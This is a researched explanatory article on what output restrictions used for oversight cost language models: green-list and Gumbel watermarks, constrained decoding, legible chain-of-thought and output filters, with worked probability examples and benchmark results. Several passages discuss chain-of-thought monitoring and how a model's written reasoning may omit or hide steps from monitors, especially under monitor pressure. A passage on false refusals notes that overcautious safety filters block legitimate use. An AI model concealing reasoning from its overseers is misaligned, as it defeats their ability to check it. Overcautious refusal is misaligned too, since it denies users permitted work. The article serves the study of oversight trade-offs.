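# What It Costs an AI Model to Have Its Output Restricted for Oversight

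## How overseers restrict a model's output, and what counts as a cost

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers, auditors, regulators and customers mostly have to rely on that text to check the model, so several oversight measures put conditions on it. The text may have to carry a hidden statistical mark, fit a template, show the model's reasoning in readable form, or pass a check before anyone receives it. Each condition makes some outputs less likely or impossible, sometimes including the best one available. Researchers have tried to measure how much users and developers lose this way, partly because a developer that loses too much has a reason to drop a condition its competitors don't impose.

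### From scores to text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through one step of generation with a toy vocabulary of four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for". The network gives each possible next token a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. This gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. These probabilities are the model's output distribution. A program draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Since every text is a series of such draws, the distributions at each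 step together determine the probability of every possible text.

Whoever runs the model can change the token probabilities without changing the network. Dividing all the scores by a "temperature" below 1 before the softmax makes the leading candidate more likely. The probability of "all" rises to 59% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 95% at 0.1. The limiting case is always taking the top token, which Jurafsky and Martin warn produces generic and often repetitive text.

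Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. In the toy example it is about 1.75 bits, a little below the 2 bits of four equally likely words, and it falls to about 0.3 bits at a temperature of 0.1. *SSG* (2026), a paper on watermarking, calls tasks "low-entropy" when a few tokens hold most of the probability and the rest have almost none. This is common in computer code and in names. The token after "Barack", for example, is nearly always "Obama". Entropy matters here because a restriction may do no noticeable harm if it moves probability among several decent candidates, but does immediate damage if it removes the only good one. The damage can also spread, since the model has to continue from the text already there.

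### Four restrictions

A watermark lets someone establish later that a model wrote a text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for wanting one, including automated social media accounts, fake news, cheating on coursework and the need to keep machine-written text out of future training data. Before each token is sampled, a program seeds a random number generator with the previous token, uses it to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", and adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. Anyone who knows the seeding rule can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. Watermarked text contains far more of them than human writing, which should contain about as many as chance predicts.

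Suppose that in the toy example "the" and "that" are green and the bonus is 2, a value that Kirchenbauer and colleagues also used. "The" rises from 33% to 67%, and "all" drops from 44% to 12%. Both words continue the phrase acceptably, so a reader would notice nothing. The same paper also describes a simpler rule that bans red tokens outright, so "Obama" cannot follow "Barack" whenever the random split makes "Obama" red. The bonus is much gentler, since a red token that starts at 99% stays at about 93% even if all its rivals are green. Distortion-free watermarks instead use a secret key to steer the random draw, so the probability of any single output stays the same when averaged over all keys.

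Format rules, by contrast, are meant to produce output that software, or an auditor with many logged answers, can reliably split into its parts. A common choice is JSON, a notation for labeled data fields. The rule can be applied in the prompt or during sampling. An instruction in the prompt ("answer in JSON with these fields") becomes part of the text that the network reads, so it can shift every score that follows. Constrained decoding applies the rule during sampling. At each step, a program finds which tokens could still lead to a valid document, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest. If a grammar ruled out "all" in the toy example, "the" would go to 59%, "your" to 27% and "that" to 14%.

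Developers adopt structured formats mostly to connect models to other software, and rarely for oversight. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes structured output as the default interface between models and software, used whenever a model calls a function or operates a tool. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from industry's need for reliable formats. The evidence in both papers is still relevant to oversight, because a given instruction or mask affects the output distribution in the same way whether an auditor or a billing system reads the result. However, Lee and colleagues limit their findings to formats that govern presentation. They caution against extending these findings to grammars that encode what a correct answer looks like, as in writing code, and an audit template could be either kind.

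Legible reasoning concerns the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes the hope that people or automated monitors can evaluate more than the final answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, compare this with the written opinions that courts must publish to explain their decisions. They trained a model by rewarding it for correct solutions that a smaller model could check. Overseers can also intervene during sampling by masking tokens in the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tried a mild version that forces the reasoning to open with a set phrase.

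The remaining way to restrict output is through the choice of architecture. A developer who wants a model's reasoning written out may have to give up designs that let the network do more of its work internally. One such design, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times for each token, which adds computation that never appears as text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) endorses an earlier argument that readable reasoning is a matter of luck, and lists several ways to lose it, including internal reasoning and training a model under pressure from the monitor that reads its reasoning.

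Readable text does not guarantee oversight, which makes it harder to say what a developer gains by restricting a model's output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the text includes all the reasoning the answer needed). Faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer, is a further property that needs its own evidence. A model could write clearly, with all the drawbacks of that restriction, and still leave out the step an overseer most needed to see.

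Output filters act last. A separate classifier checks what the model has written and blocks anything it classifies as disallowed. The filter doesn't change the model's probabilities, so an answer that passes is the same one the user would have received without it, perhaps a little later. Filtering overlaps somewhat with constrained decoding, since a mask can also stop the model from generating prohibited words, and Nguyen and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment of that kind.

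### Kinds of cost

Researchers and developers often call these losses a "tax". Wiktionary traces *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It meant the capability that someone gives up by insisting on an AI that reliably tries to do what they want. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) brought the term into experimental work. The terms "legibility tax" and "format tax" came later.

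Restricting a model's output can reduce its accuracy, worsen its writing, or cause false refusals, and some of these losses are harder to measure than others. Lost accuracy is the easiest to measure because many benchmarks come with known answers. Measuring writing quality requires a judge, often another language model, which may mark a response down for its markup rather than its prose. Lee and colleagues checked for this by stripping the markup from each response and having the prose judged again. False refusals, where a system turns down a harmless request or blocks a harmless answer, can be missing from an accuracy score, since a benchmark of mathematics problems contains little that would trigger a filter. Jan Leike still counts them as a performance loss in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, citing OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safety measures made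 it harder to use for some legitimate purposes.

Extra computation usually adds delay, though not always in proportion. Constrained decoding adds few tokens, but a program must work out which tokens are permitted at every step, and Nguyen and colleagues note that this work grows with the complexity of the format. When a required format makes answers worse, a common remedy is to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer in a second pass. This roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the user waits for both passes.

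Lost accuracy and extra computation are also partly interchangeable. Leike proposes measuring how much more computation the restricted model needs to match the unrestricted model's score. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the extra computation, or tax, is 100%. (The post also gives a tax of 40% for producing four answers on a tenth of all tasks. Counted as extra computation, that is three more answers on a tenth of tasks, or 30%.) The conversion is useful because it turns a benchmark score into something close to money, but it works only where more computation can recover the lost accuracy, which it can't if the restriction has made the right answer impossible.

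Leike counts the effort of developing a safety measure and the time it adds before release as costs separate from performance. A developer bears these roughly once per model, while a loss of speed or accuracy recurs with every query.

Forgone capability is the hardest cost to detect. If a developer avoids an architecture because it would move reasoning out of readable text, no test of the finished model will reveal the loss, because the loss is the difference between that model and one that nobody built. It could be zero, if the avoided design is no better, or it could exceed every other cost on the list.

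### What a fair comparison requires

Lee and colleagues define the format tax as performance with free-form output minus performance when a format is required. Similar subtractions measure the effects of the other restrictions, though it is easy to subtract the wrong quantities. A negative result means that the restriction improved performance.

Differences between prompts have caused the most trouble in these comparisons. If one run asks for an ordinary answer and another asks for JSON and also masks invalid tokens, any gap between their results mixes the effect of the instruction with the effect of the mask. Nguyen and colleagues argue that much of the damage attributed to constrained decoding came from such mismatches, and they insist on the same prompt and expected format in both runs. That is the right way to test the mask. But for an overseer deciding whether to require a format at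 all, the relevant baseline is still the free-form answer, because the instruction is part of the requirement. Lee and colleagues ran both comparisons, so they can tell how much of the loss comes from the instruction and how much from the mask.

Token budgets also need to match, since a model allowed to write more before answering often does better. Lee and colleagues capped every turn at 8,192 tokens, but total use can still differ under that cap. The two-pass method gets a second turn with its own allowance, so the accuracy it recovers comes partly from extra computation, which the comparison should count.

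Both runs should also use the same questions, and the analysis should compare the results question by question. Suppose a model answers 420 of 500 questions correctly in free form and 400 in JSON. If the switch to JSON lost 20 questions and gained none, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If it lost 70 and gained 50, the gap is still 4 percentage points, but it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. McNemar's test, which Lee and colleagues used, distinguishes these cases because it counts only the questions on which the two runs disagree. When the model samples at random, even two free-form runs will disagree on some questions.

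Scoring is the last source of error. An automatic grader has to find the answer before marking it, and graders built for plain text have trouble with markup. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, the first grader rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the answer key had "3,5,7", and "10%" where it had "10". It made such mistakes more often on formatted answers than on free-form ones, so it overstated the loss caused by the format. Replacing it with a language model that checked for mathematical equivalence cut the average measured loss from 10.1 to 6.6 percentage points.

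The stricter grader is defensible, because a program cannot use a correct answer it cannot find. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer that could not be extracted as an error, so their scoring credits constrained decoding for every correct answer it makes readable. Lee and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer whether or not its format was valid. The lenient rule is also defensible, and it comes closer to isolating a loss of reasoning.

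Researchers can't switch off a restriction imposed through training or architecture and run the same model again for comparison. Kirchner and colleagues had to train a separate model for correctness alone to compare with their legible one. Fairly estimating what a forgone architecture would have offered takes even more work, because someone has to build both designs with comparable data and computation and test them side by side.

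## What the mathematics says about when a restriction must hurt

Researchers can calculate part of the harm a restriction causes using only the model's probabilities. The results apply to any model, but only under assumptions that often don't hold in real deployments.

### Masking when the right answer is allowed

Constrained decoding makes the same small change at every step. Let P be the probability of a token given the text so far, and let Z be the total probability of all the tokens that could still lead to a valid text. The masked probability is

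P / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other token.

Z can't exceed 1, so no permitted token becomes less likely. Nguyen and colleagues extend this to whole answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so masking changes the probability of a valid answer with n tokens to

P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

The divisor is at most 1, so masking cannot lower the chance of sampling the correct answer. It raises that chance whenever the mask removes a token the model might otherwise have written along the way. Suppose a model gives the right answer in the right format 30% of the time, and one step on the way to it carries a 20% risk of a missing quotation mark. A mask that rules out this error raises the chance to 37.5%. Masking also cannot make greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, lose a correct answer it would have produced anyway, because every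 token of that answer is permitted and still has the highest probability.

The gain grows as the mask rules out more wrong answers. If every answer in a competition is an integer from 0 to 999, for example, the mask can exclude everything else. Models that often break the rules should also gain more, because the mask has more to remove. Consistent with this, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when the constraint suited the target, the small model Gemma-2-2B benefited more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

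The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning are identical in both runs, and that the format admits the correct answer. It also treats "the correct answer" as one exact sequence of tokens, although many questions have several acceptable answers. For example, a model might answer "1/2" 70% of the time, "0.5" 5% of the time and "0.2", which is wrong, 25% of the time, where each answer is assumed to be a single token. If a format accepts only decimals, masking removes "1/2" and raises the probability of "0.5" to 5/30, or 17%. Under lenient scoring that accepts both "1/2" and "0.5", accuracy falls from 75% to 17%. Nguyen and colleagues' stricter scoring rejects "1/2", so accuracy rises from 5% to 17%. The theorem holds in both cases, but it describes accuracy only under the strict scoring.

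Tokens cause a related problem, because a model can often write the same text with different tokens. It might normally write an opening brace and a quotation mark as a single token, but a crude mask forces it to use two. The finished text is valid, but the model has to continue from a token sequence it would rarely have produced. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy, and proposed a decoding method that avoids it.

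### When the rule covers the reasoning

The algebra still works if the output is a pair of a chain of thought and a final answer. Masking cannot make any permitted pair less likely. Accuracy may still fall, because it is the total probability of all the pairs with the right answer, and the mask may remove the best chains of thought leading to that answer.

For example, suppose a model reasons in ordinary prose 80% of the time and gets 90% of those answers right. The other 20% of the time, it fills in a rigid table and gets half right. Its overall accuracy is 82%. If an auditor requires the table, accuracy falls to 50%, even though the rule excludes no correct final answer and makes every correct table five times as likely as before.

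Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. Accuracy is zero if the rule excludes every correct pair and perfect if it keeps only correct pairs. Any practical rule keeps some correct pairs and some incorrect ones, so it can raise or lower accuracy. They add that nobody can generally predict the quality of the resulting reasoning. A rule about how a model must reason therefore has no guarantee like the one for answers, and researchers have to measure any harm to performance.

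*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper result for rules that leave no room for reasoning. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive stages of computation before it emits a token. Suppose the input is a map of one-way streets and the question is whether any route leads from one junction to another. If the format permits only "yes" or "no", the model must work out the answer within that fixed number of stages.

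Earlier work had shown that circuits in a class called TC⁰, whose depth stays constant however long the input is, can reproduce one such step. The street-map problem is among the hardest in a class called NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer the yes-or-no question correctly for every map, however its developers train it.

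Writing intermediate steps removes this limit. For any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, some fixed-depth transformer can simulate it by writing one token per machine step. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a format rule can preserve this power if it lets the model reason before answering and strictly constrains only the answer. This is consistent with the no-harm proof because Nguyen and colleagues compare two runs with the same reasoning, whereas an answer-only format removes the reasoning from one run.

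The result concerns the worst case as inputs grow, so a model may still answer most everyday questions well in one token. It also covers only formats with a finite number of possible outputs, and Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether it holds for others. Their positive result relies on a transformer built for one particular Turing machine, which is very different from a trained model. They also tested the practical idea on nine models with GSM-Symbolic, a set of math word problems whose answers are formulas. Letting the models reason freely and constraining only the formulas gave accuracy 3 to 18 percentage points higher than constraining everything from the first token. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the models wrote roughly five to sixteen times as many tokens.

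### Masking and exact conditioning

A mask permits any token that could lead to a valid text, however unlikely the model is to reach one from there. An alternative is to start from the model's probabilities for complete texts, discard the invalid texts, and rescale the rest. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, use this definition, which Park and colleagues introduced for grammars in 2024. Under exact conditioning, the probability of a valid text is

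P(text) / V,

where V is the total probability of all valid texts. Every valid text gains by the same factor. Under masking the factor depends on the path, and this can make a large difference.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, only 1% of the model's continuations are valid, while after B all of them are. The correct answer starts with B, and we assume the model always completes it correctly after B. Both first tokens can lead to a valid text, so the mask allows both. If the model picks A, the mask forces it into one of the rare valid continuations. V, the probability that the model would write a valid text without the mask, is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1, or 0.109.

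| Outcome | Unrestricted | Masking | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid text starting with A | 0.9% | 90% | 8% |
| Correct answer, starting with B | 10% | 10% | 92% |
| Invalid text | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

Masking does no harm here in the sense of the proof, since the correct answer keeps the 10% probability it had in the unrestricted model. But nearly all the probability that belonged to invalid texts has gone to a wrong answer that the unrestricted model would almost never have written. Another way of enforcing the same rule would make the correct answer's probability 82 percentage points higher.

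Masking can also be more accurate than exact conditioning. If the only valid text starting with A had been the right answer, masking would have produced it 90% of the time and exact conditioning 8%. Exact conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, which helps accuracy to the extent that those probabilities favor correct texts.

At each step, exact conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would produce a valid text, and then rescales. In the example, this gives 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B before rescaling. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking agrees with exact conditioning at a given step only if this chance is the same for every permitted token. They measured the gap between the two methods as a total variation distance, which runs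 from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Qwen3-8B on strings of balanced parentheses, the gap reached 0.996, an extreme case because the unmasked model had only about a one-in-ten-million chance of producing a valid string. On small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

Closing the gap takes computation. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating the exact chance of a valid ending is #P-hard for general grammars, so no efficient method is known. Sampling whole texts and discarding the invalid ones avoids the calculation, but nearly all of them may be invalid. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for database test files in a set format, 2 of 500 attempts were valid.

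Some methods approximate exact conditioning with less computation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, trained a small predictor to estimate the chance of a valid ending from information that the masking software already tracks. On average across their test grammars, it brought the output four to five times closer to exact conditioning than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while a method based on repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

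Developers can instead train the model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) did this and improved greedy constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes, without adding computation to each query. So a model restricted only by a mask can perform well below what it could achieve with training, though some of the gain may have come from also rewarding outputs that fitted the input. For everyday formats, the choice between masking and exact conditioning may matter less than these results suggest, since Lee and colleagues traced most of the format tax to the instruction in the prompt.

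### Green lists and predictable text

The bonus in a green-list watermark shifts probability between tokens that all remain possible. If the bonus is δ and the green tokens together had probability g beforehand, then

a green token goes from P to P × e^δ / D, and a red token goes from P to P / D,

where D = 1 + (e^δ − 1) × g. With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.4.

At the highest entropy, where all tokens are equally likely, the bonus does no harm, and at zero entropy it changes nothing. In between, the watermark shifts the output toward tokens that were less likely under the original model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues bound this shift using the average negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability under the original model. For unmarked text, this average equals the entropy. Averaged over random green lists, the watermark can multiply it by at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ, where γ is the green share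 of the vocabulary. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the limit is about 4.2 times the original entropy.

The limit is reassuring for prose, but much less so for text that has to be exactly right. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens of code, giving the correct token a 99% probability and a wrong one 1% at each step. Without a watermark, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With a watermark of δ = 2, suppose the correct token is red at half the steps and the wrong token always has the opposite color. The correct token's probability then falls to about 93% at red steps and rises to about 99.9% at green ones, which cuts the chance of an error-free run to about 3%. The gains can't make up for the losses because a 99% probability can rise by at most one percentage point.

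The figure depends on the colors. If the 1% were spread over many wrong tokens, half of them green at every step, the chance would be about 9%. In real code, some of the unlikely tokens would also be harmless, such as a different variable name. Still, *CATMark* (2025) also warns that changing a confident prediction can break a working program. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' limit does not rule this out. In the example, the average negative log probability roughly triples, which is within the limit, but it starts so low that it is still small after tripling.

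The watermark also achieves very little here. About 53 of the run's 100 tokens would be green, compared with 50 expected by chance and 70 required by the detection threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. A watermark can therefore damage highly predictable text and still go undetected, unless that text is part of a longer passage with more varied wording.

This assumes sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding would be unaffected in this example, because the score of a token at 99% exceeds that of a token at 1% by about 4.6, which is more than the bonus of 2. In general, a green token overtakes a red favorite only if it starts with more than about 14% of the favorite's probability. Greedy decoding therefore still chooses any token above 88%, whichever tokens are green.

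### Watermarks with no cost on average

The colors in a green list are random, but in the code example the gains and losses don't cancel out. The correct token's probability averages about 96.5% over the two colors, below its original 99%. The watermark in *BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fair coin flip, derived from a secret key, to decide which half of the vocabulary gains probability, and it sizes each shift so that the two outcomes average to the original distribution. A token at 99% can rise to 100% at most, so the other outcome can't lower it below 98%.

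Gumbel sampling gets the same average without changing the probabilities at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed it in 2022, and Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, sets out the procedure. A program combines the secret key with the last few tokens to generate a number U between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest value of

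P / (−ln U).

In the toy distribution from earlier, "all" has a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. If their numbers are 0.30, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.60, the four values come to about 0.37, 3.1, 0.22 and 0.16, so the program picks "the", which has the largest value. With other numbers it could pick another word. The rule works like a race in which each token finishes after a random time, and tokens with higher probability tend to finish sooner. When these times are exponentially distributed, each token's chance of winning is exactly its probability P. The run of 100 code tokens therefore keeps its 37% chance of being error-free, averaged over keys.

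A detector with the key can regenerate the numbers and check those of the tokens that appear. In ordinary text, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, but in watermarked text they cluster toward 1 because the sampler favors tokens with high numbers. When one token has probability 1, the sampler picks it whatever its number, so the number doesn't help detect the watermark. Lattimore concludes that distortion-free watermarking is impossible without entropy. A developer that normally uses greedy decoding would have to introduce some randomness to use this watermark, and any loss from that randomness would also be due to the watermark.

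The guarantee concerns an average over keys, while a provider may use a single key for a long time. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) defines the guarantee for a single text, so it does not cover how two texts made with the same key relate to each other. In Gumbel sampling, the random numbers depend only on the key and the preceding tokens, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a user takes two samples and can recognize a correct one. The user gets a correct answer 75% of the time if the samples are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are identical. If the answer is wrong, every user who asks in the same words gets the same wrong answer until the provider changes the key.

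Repetition can also distort a single text. Whenever the same few tokens recur, the program generates the same numbers and favors the same continuation. Kuditipudi and colleagues found the effect clearly noticeable with prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies, and they therefore deny that Aaronson's scheme is distortion-free. Lattimore applies a different standard and calls the scheme non-distortionary, explicitly setting aside the fact that its numbers are only pseudorandom. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) states that such schemes preserve the distribution under explicit assumptions about randomness. The exact guarantee it attributes to SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, covers one token at a time.

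Each known remedy has a drawback. Kuditipudi and colleagues start each text at a random point in a long sequence of key numbers, which restores variety but slows detection as the sequence grows. Another method marks only tokens whose context is new and samples normally elsewhere, so it marks less of a repetitive passage. Adding a second random draw after the keyed one gives variety with less computation, but *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) finds that a two-stage version of this method no longer preserves each token's probability exactly.

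### Filters as conditioning

Output filters fit the same framework as exact conditioning, with "accepted by the filter" in place of "valid". If the system generates a new draft each time the filter blocks one, the probability of an accepted text is

P(text) / a,

where a is the total probability of all accepted texts. The odds between accepted texts stay as they were, so the only quality a harmless user loses is in the harmless text that the filter removes. The average number of drafts is 1/a. A filter that accepts 99% of drafts adds about 1% to the generation cost, plus the cost of running the filter itself. In the example with A and B, a filter that checked for validity would deliver the correct answer 92% of the time, but would need about nine drafts on average.

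If the system sends a refusal instead of trying again, each blocked draft leaves the user without an answer. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to a harmless question are right, and the filter wrongly blocks a tenth of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The user then gets a right answer 72% of the time. If the model instead writes a new draft after each block, this rises to 78%. It stays below 80% because the filter blocks a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

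Redrafting a blocked answer helps only if some drafts would pass. A filter might block 1% of harmless answers. If it blocks 1 draft in 100 on every question, a second attempt would nearly always succeed. If it instead blocks every draft on one question in 100, perhaps because those questions concern poisons or explosives, no number of attempts would help, and some users would get no answer even though the false-refusal rate is the same.

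## Experiments on watermarked text

A watermark can reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly while leaving its prose as fluent as before, so how harmful the watermark appears depends heavily on what researchers measure.

### From perplexity to task accuracy

Early studies mostly reported perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a second language model. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the second model gives to the text's tokens. A perplexity of 5 means the second model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Natural text usually scores low, and a watermark that pushes a model toward unlikely tokens raises the score. Some studies also measured similarity by converting the watermarked text and a human-written text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning,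 then comparing the lists.

Perplexity and similarity take little effort to compute because neither needs questions with known answers, and researchers still use them. In *Learning to Watermark*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) used only these two measures to judge the text quality of seven watermarks. The measures sometimes ranked the watermarks differently. On GPT-J-6B, one of Wang and colleagues' own schemes had a perplexity of 9.6, far below the 16.5 of an ordinary green list, but its text was slightly less similar to the human reference.

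In 2024 Anirudh Ajith, Sameer Singh and Danish Pruthi found that perplexity does not reliably predict how much a watermark harms a model's performance on tasks. One reason is that repetitive text is easy to predict, so repetition can improve a text's perplexity even though readers would immediately notice it as a fault. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) tested Gumbel sampling, the keyed race between tokens described in the previous section, on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base. The watermarked news text had a perplexity of 4.89, slightly better than the 4.92 of unmarked text, but about 18% of its three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 4% in unmarked text.

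Perplexity can also miss factual errors. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) examined watermarked text token by token and found many incorrect facts among the tokens with low perplexity. For example, the second model may assign a wrong year in a biography as high a probability as the right one.

### Task accuracy on a diffusion model

An experiment from September 2026 shows how far accuracy and perplexity can diverge. In *DenMark*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested five watermarks on LLaDA1.5-8B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, in a flexible order.

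One of the five was a green list adapted to this process. Another was DenMark, Ma and colleagues' own scheme, which marks the meaning of a passage instead of favoring particular words. It divides the text into short blocks and uses a secret key to assign each block directions in a numerical space that represents meaning. At each step, the program draws several ways to fill some of the blanks, temporarily completes the block for each one, and keeps the one that best matches the key.

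| Benchmark | No watermark | Green list | DenMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 64.0% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science questions) | 84.3% | 73.6% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 76.3% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 57.6% | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Average | 70.6% | 63.0% | 68.9% |

The green list lowered scores by about 11 percentage points on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer can depend on a single token. If the model gives "A" 45% and "B" 35%, a bonus for "B" can change the answer from "A" to "B". DenMark barely lowered scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks but lowered them by 5.8 points on GSM8K, the only one of the four that requires a written calculation. All five watermarks scored between 51.4% and 53.2% on GSM8K. With 1,319 test problems, those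 scores are too close to rank the schemes, although each was clearly below the unmarked model.

The other three watermarks averaged between 65.2% and 66.6%. One of them, UMR, lost 5 points even though it shifts probabilities by an unbiased rule, which is meant to preserve the model's distribution on average. UMR also erases and redraws tokens that carry a weak signal, which may explain the loss.

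Perplexity did not reflect the gap between the green list and DenMark. On the same model, both raised average log perplexity by about 0.36, a rise of about 43% in perplexity itself. GPT-4o-mini, which judged writing quality, even scored the green-list text slightly higher on all three sets of prompts.

Ma and colleagues, however, measured writing quality at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.6 and benchmark accuracy at 0.1, where a model nearly always takes its top choice. The low temperature may give DenMark an advantage in accuracy, because if its candidates are nearly identical, choosing among them does little harm but also leaves little trace of the key. When Ma and colleagues raised the candidates' temperature on a sibling model, detection improved and the text got worse. They did not report how often a detector could find either watermark in the benchmark answers, so the 6-point difference in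 average accuracy may partly reflect a difference in watermark strength.

### Watermarks built into the weights

Users who download a model control the software that samples from it, so its developer may prefer to put the watermark in the weights, the numbers that define the network. Tests of these watermarks have generally found smaller losses.

OpenStamp alters the last layer of the network, which converts the model's internal state into token scores, so that the layer itself favors tokens from a set of green lists. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, found no statistically significant loss for Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag or BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Results for Mistral-7B were similar. These tests could easily miss a small loss. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so at an accuracy near 50% the standard error is about 1.5 points. In all three benchmarks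 the model also picks from given answers, so the results provide little evidence about errors that build up while it writes.

MarkTune starts from GaussMark, an earlier scheme that adds a secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights. It then trains the model further, rewarding text with a strong watermark signal and penalizing departures from high-quality text. Zhao and colleagues compared MarkTune, GaussMark and a green list built into the weights, and all three had negligible losses on MMLU. The schemes differed more on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. MarkTune came first or second on both, and its advantage over GaussMark was largest on MBPP.

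The green list in that comparison relied on distillation, in which a developer trains one copy of a model to imitate the output probabilities of a watermarked copy. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured accuracy before and after:

| Benchmark | Original model | With distilled green list | Loss in points |
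|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% | 58.5% | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | 85.0% | 82.5% | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 76.7% | 74.7% | 2.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.0% | 42.0% | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 67.5% | 1.3 |

Scharff and colleagues describe the loss of quality as limited, noting that scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and MATH stayed within about 2 points of the original. The two benchmarks they leave out of that description had the largest losses. They also trained a variant of the watermark to survive merging with other models, which reduced scores slightly less on average, but by 3.1 points on GSM8K. These losses are far smaller than the 7.6-point drop the green list caused on the diffusion model, but a developer competing on a leaderboard would still notice them.

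The green list lowered scores on MMLU more than on any other benchmark in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but less than on any other in Scharff and colleagues'. The two groups used different models and different ways of inserting the watermark, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, the conflicting results make it risky to judge a watermark by MMLU alone.

### Code, mathematics and facts

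Mathematics and code are among the hardest kinds of text to watermark because they are predictable. *WaterMod* (2025) found lower entropy in answers to GSM8K and MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, than in continuations of ordinary web text. Scharff and colleagues' distilled green list was also slightly harder to detect in mathematics. The detector found it in 98.7% of English texts and 95.8% of math answers, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake.

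Tests on mathematics and code are sometimes too small to detect losses of this size. *SSG* compared three green-list watermarks on both kinds of task, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but used only a tenth of the GSM8K problems. If those problems came from the test set, there were about 130, and the standard error could be around 4 points. A loss like the 2.5 points in Scharff and colleagues' experiment would be indistinguishable from random variation unless the analysis compared the answers problem by problem.

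Watermarking appears to do less harm on tasks that leave more freedom in wording. Feng and colleagues, whose scheme is designed so that its shifts cancel out on average, report summaries and translations comparable to those of the unmarked model.

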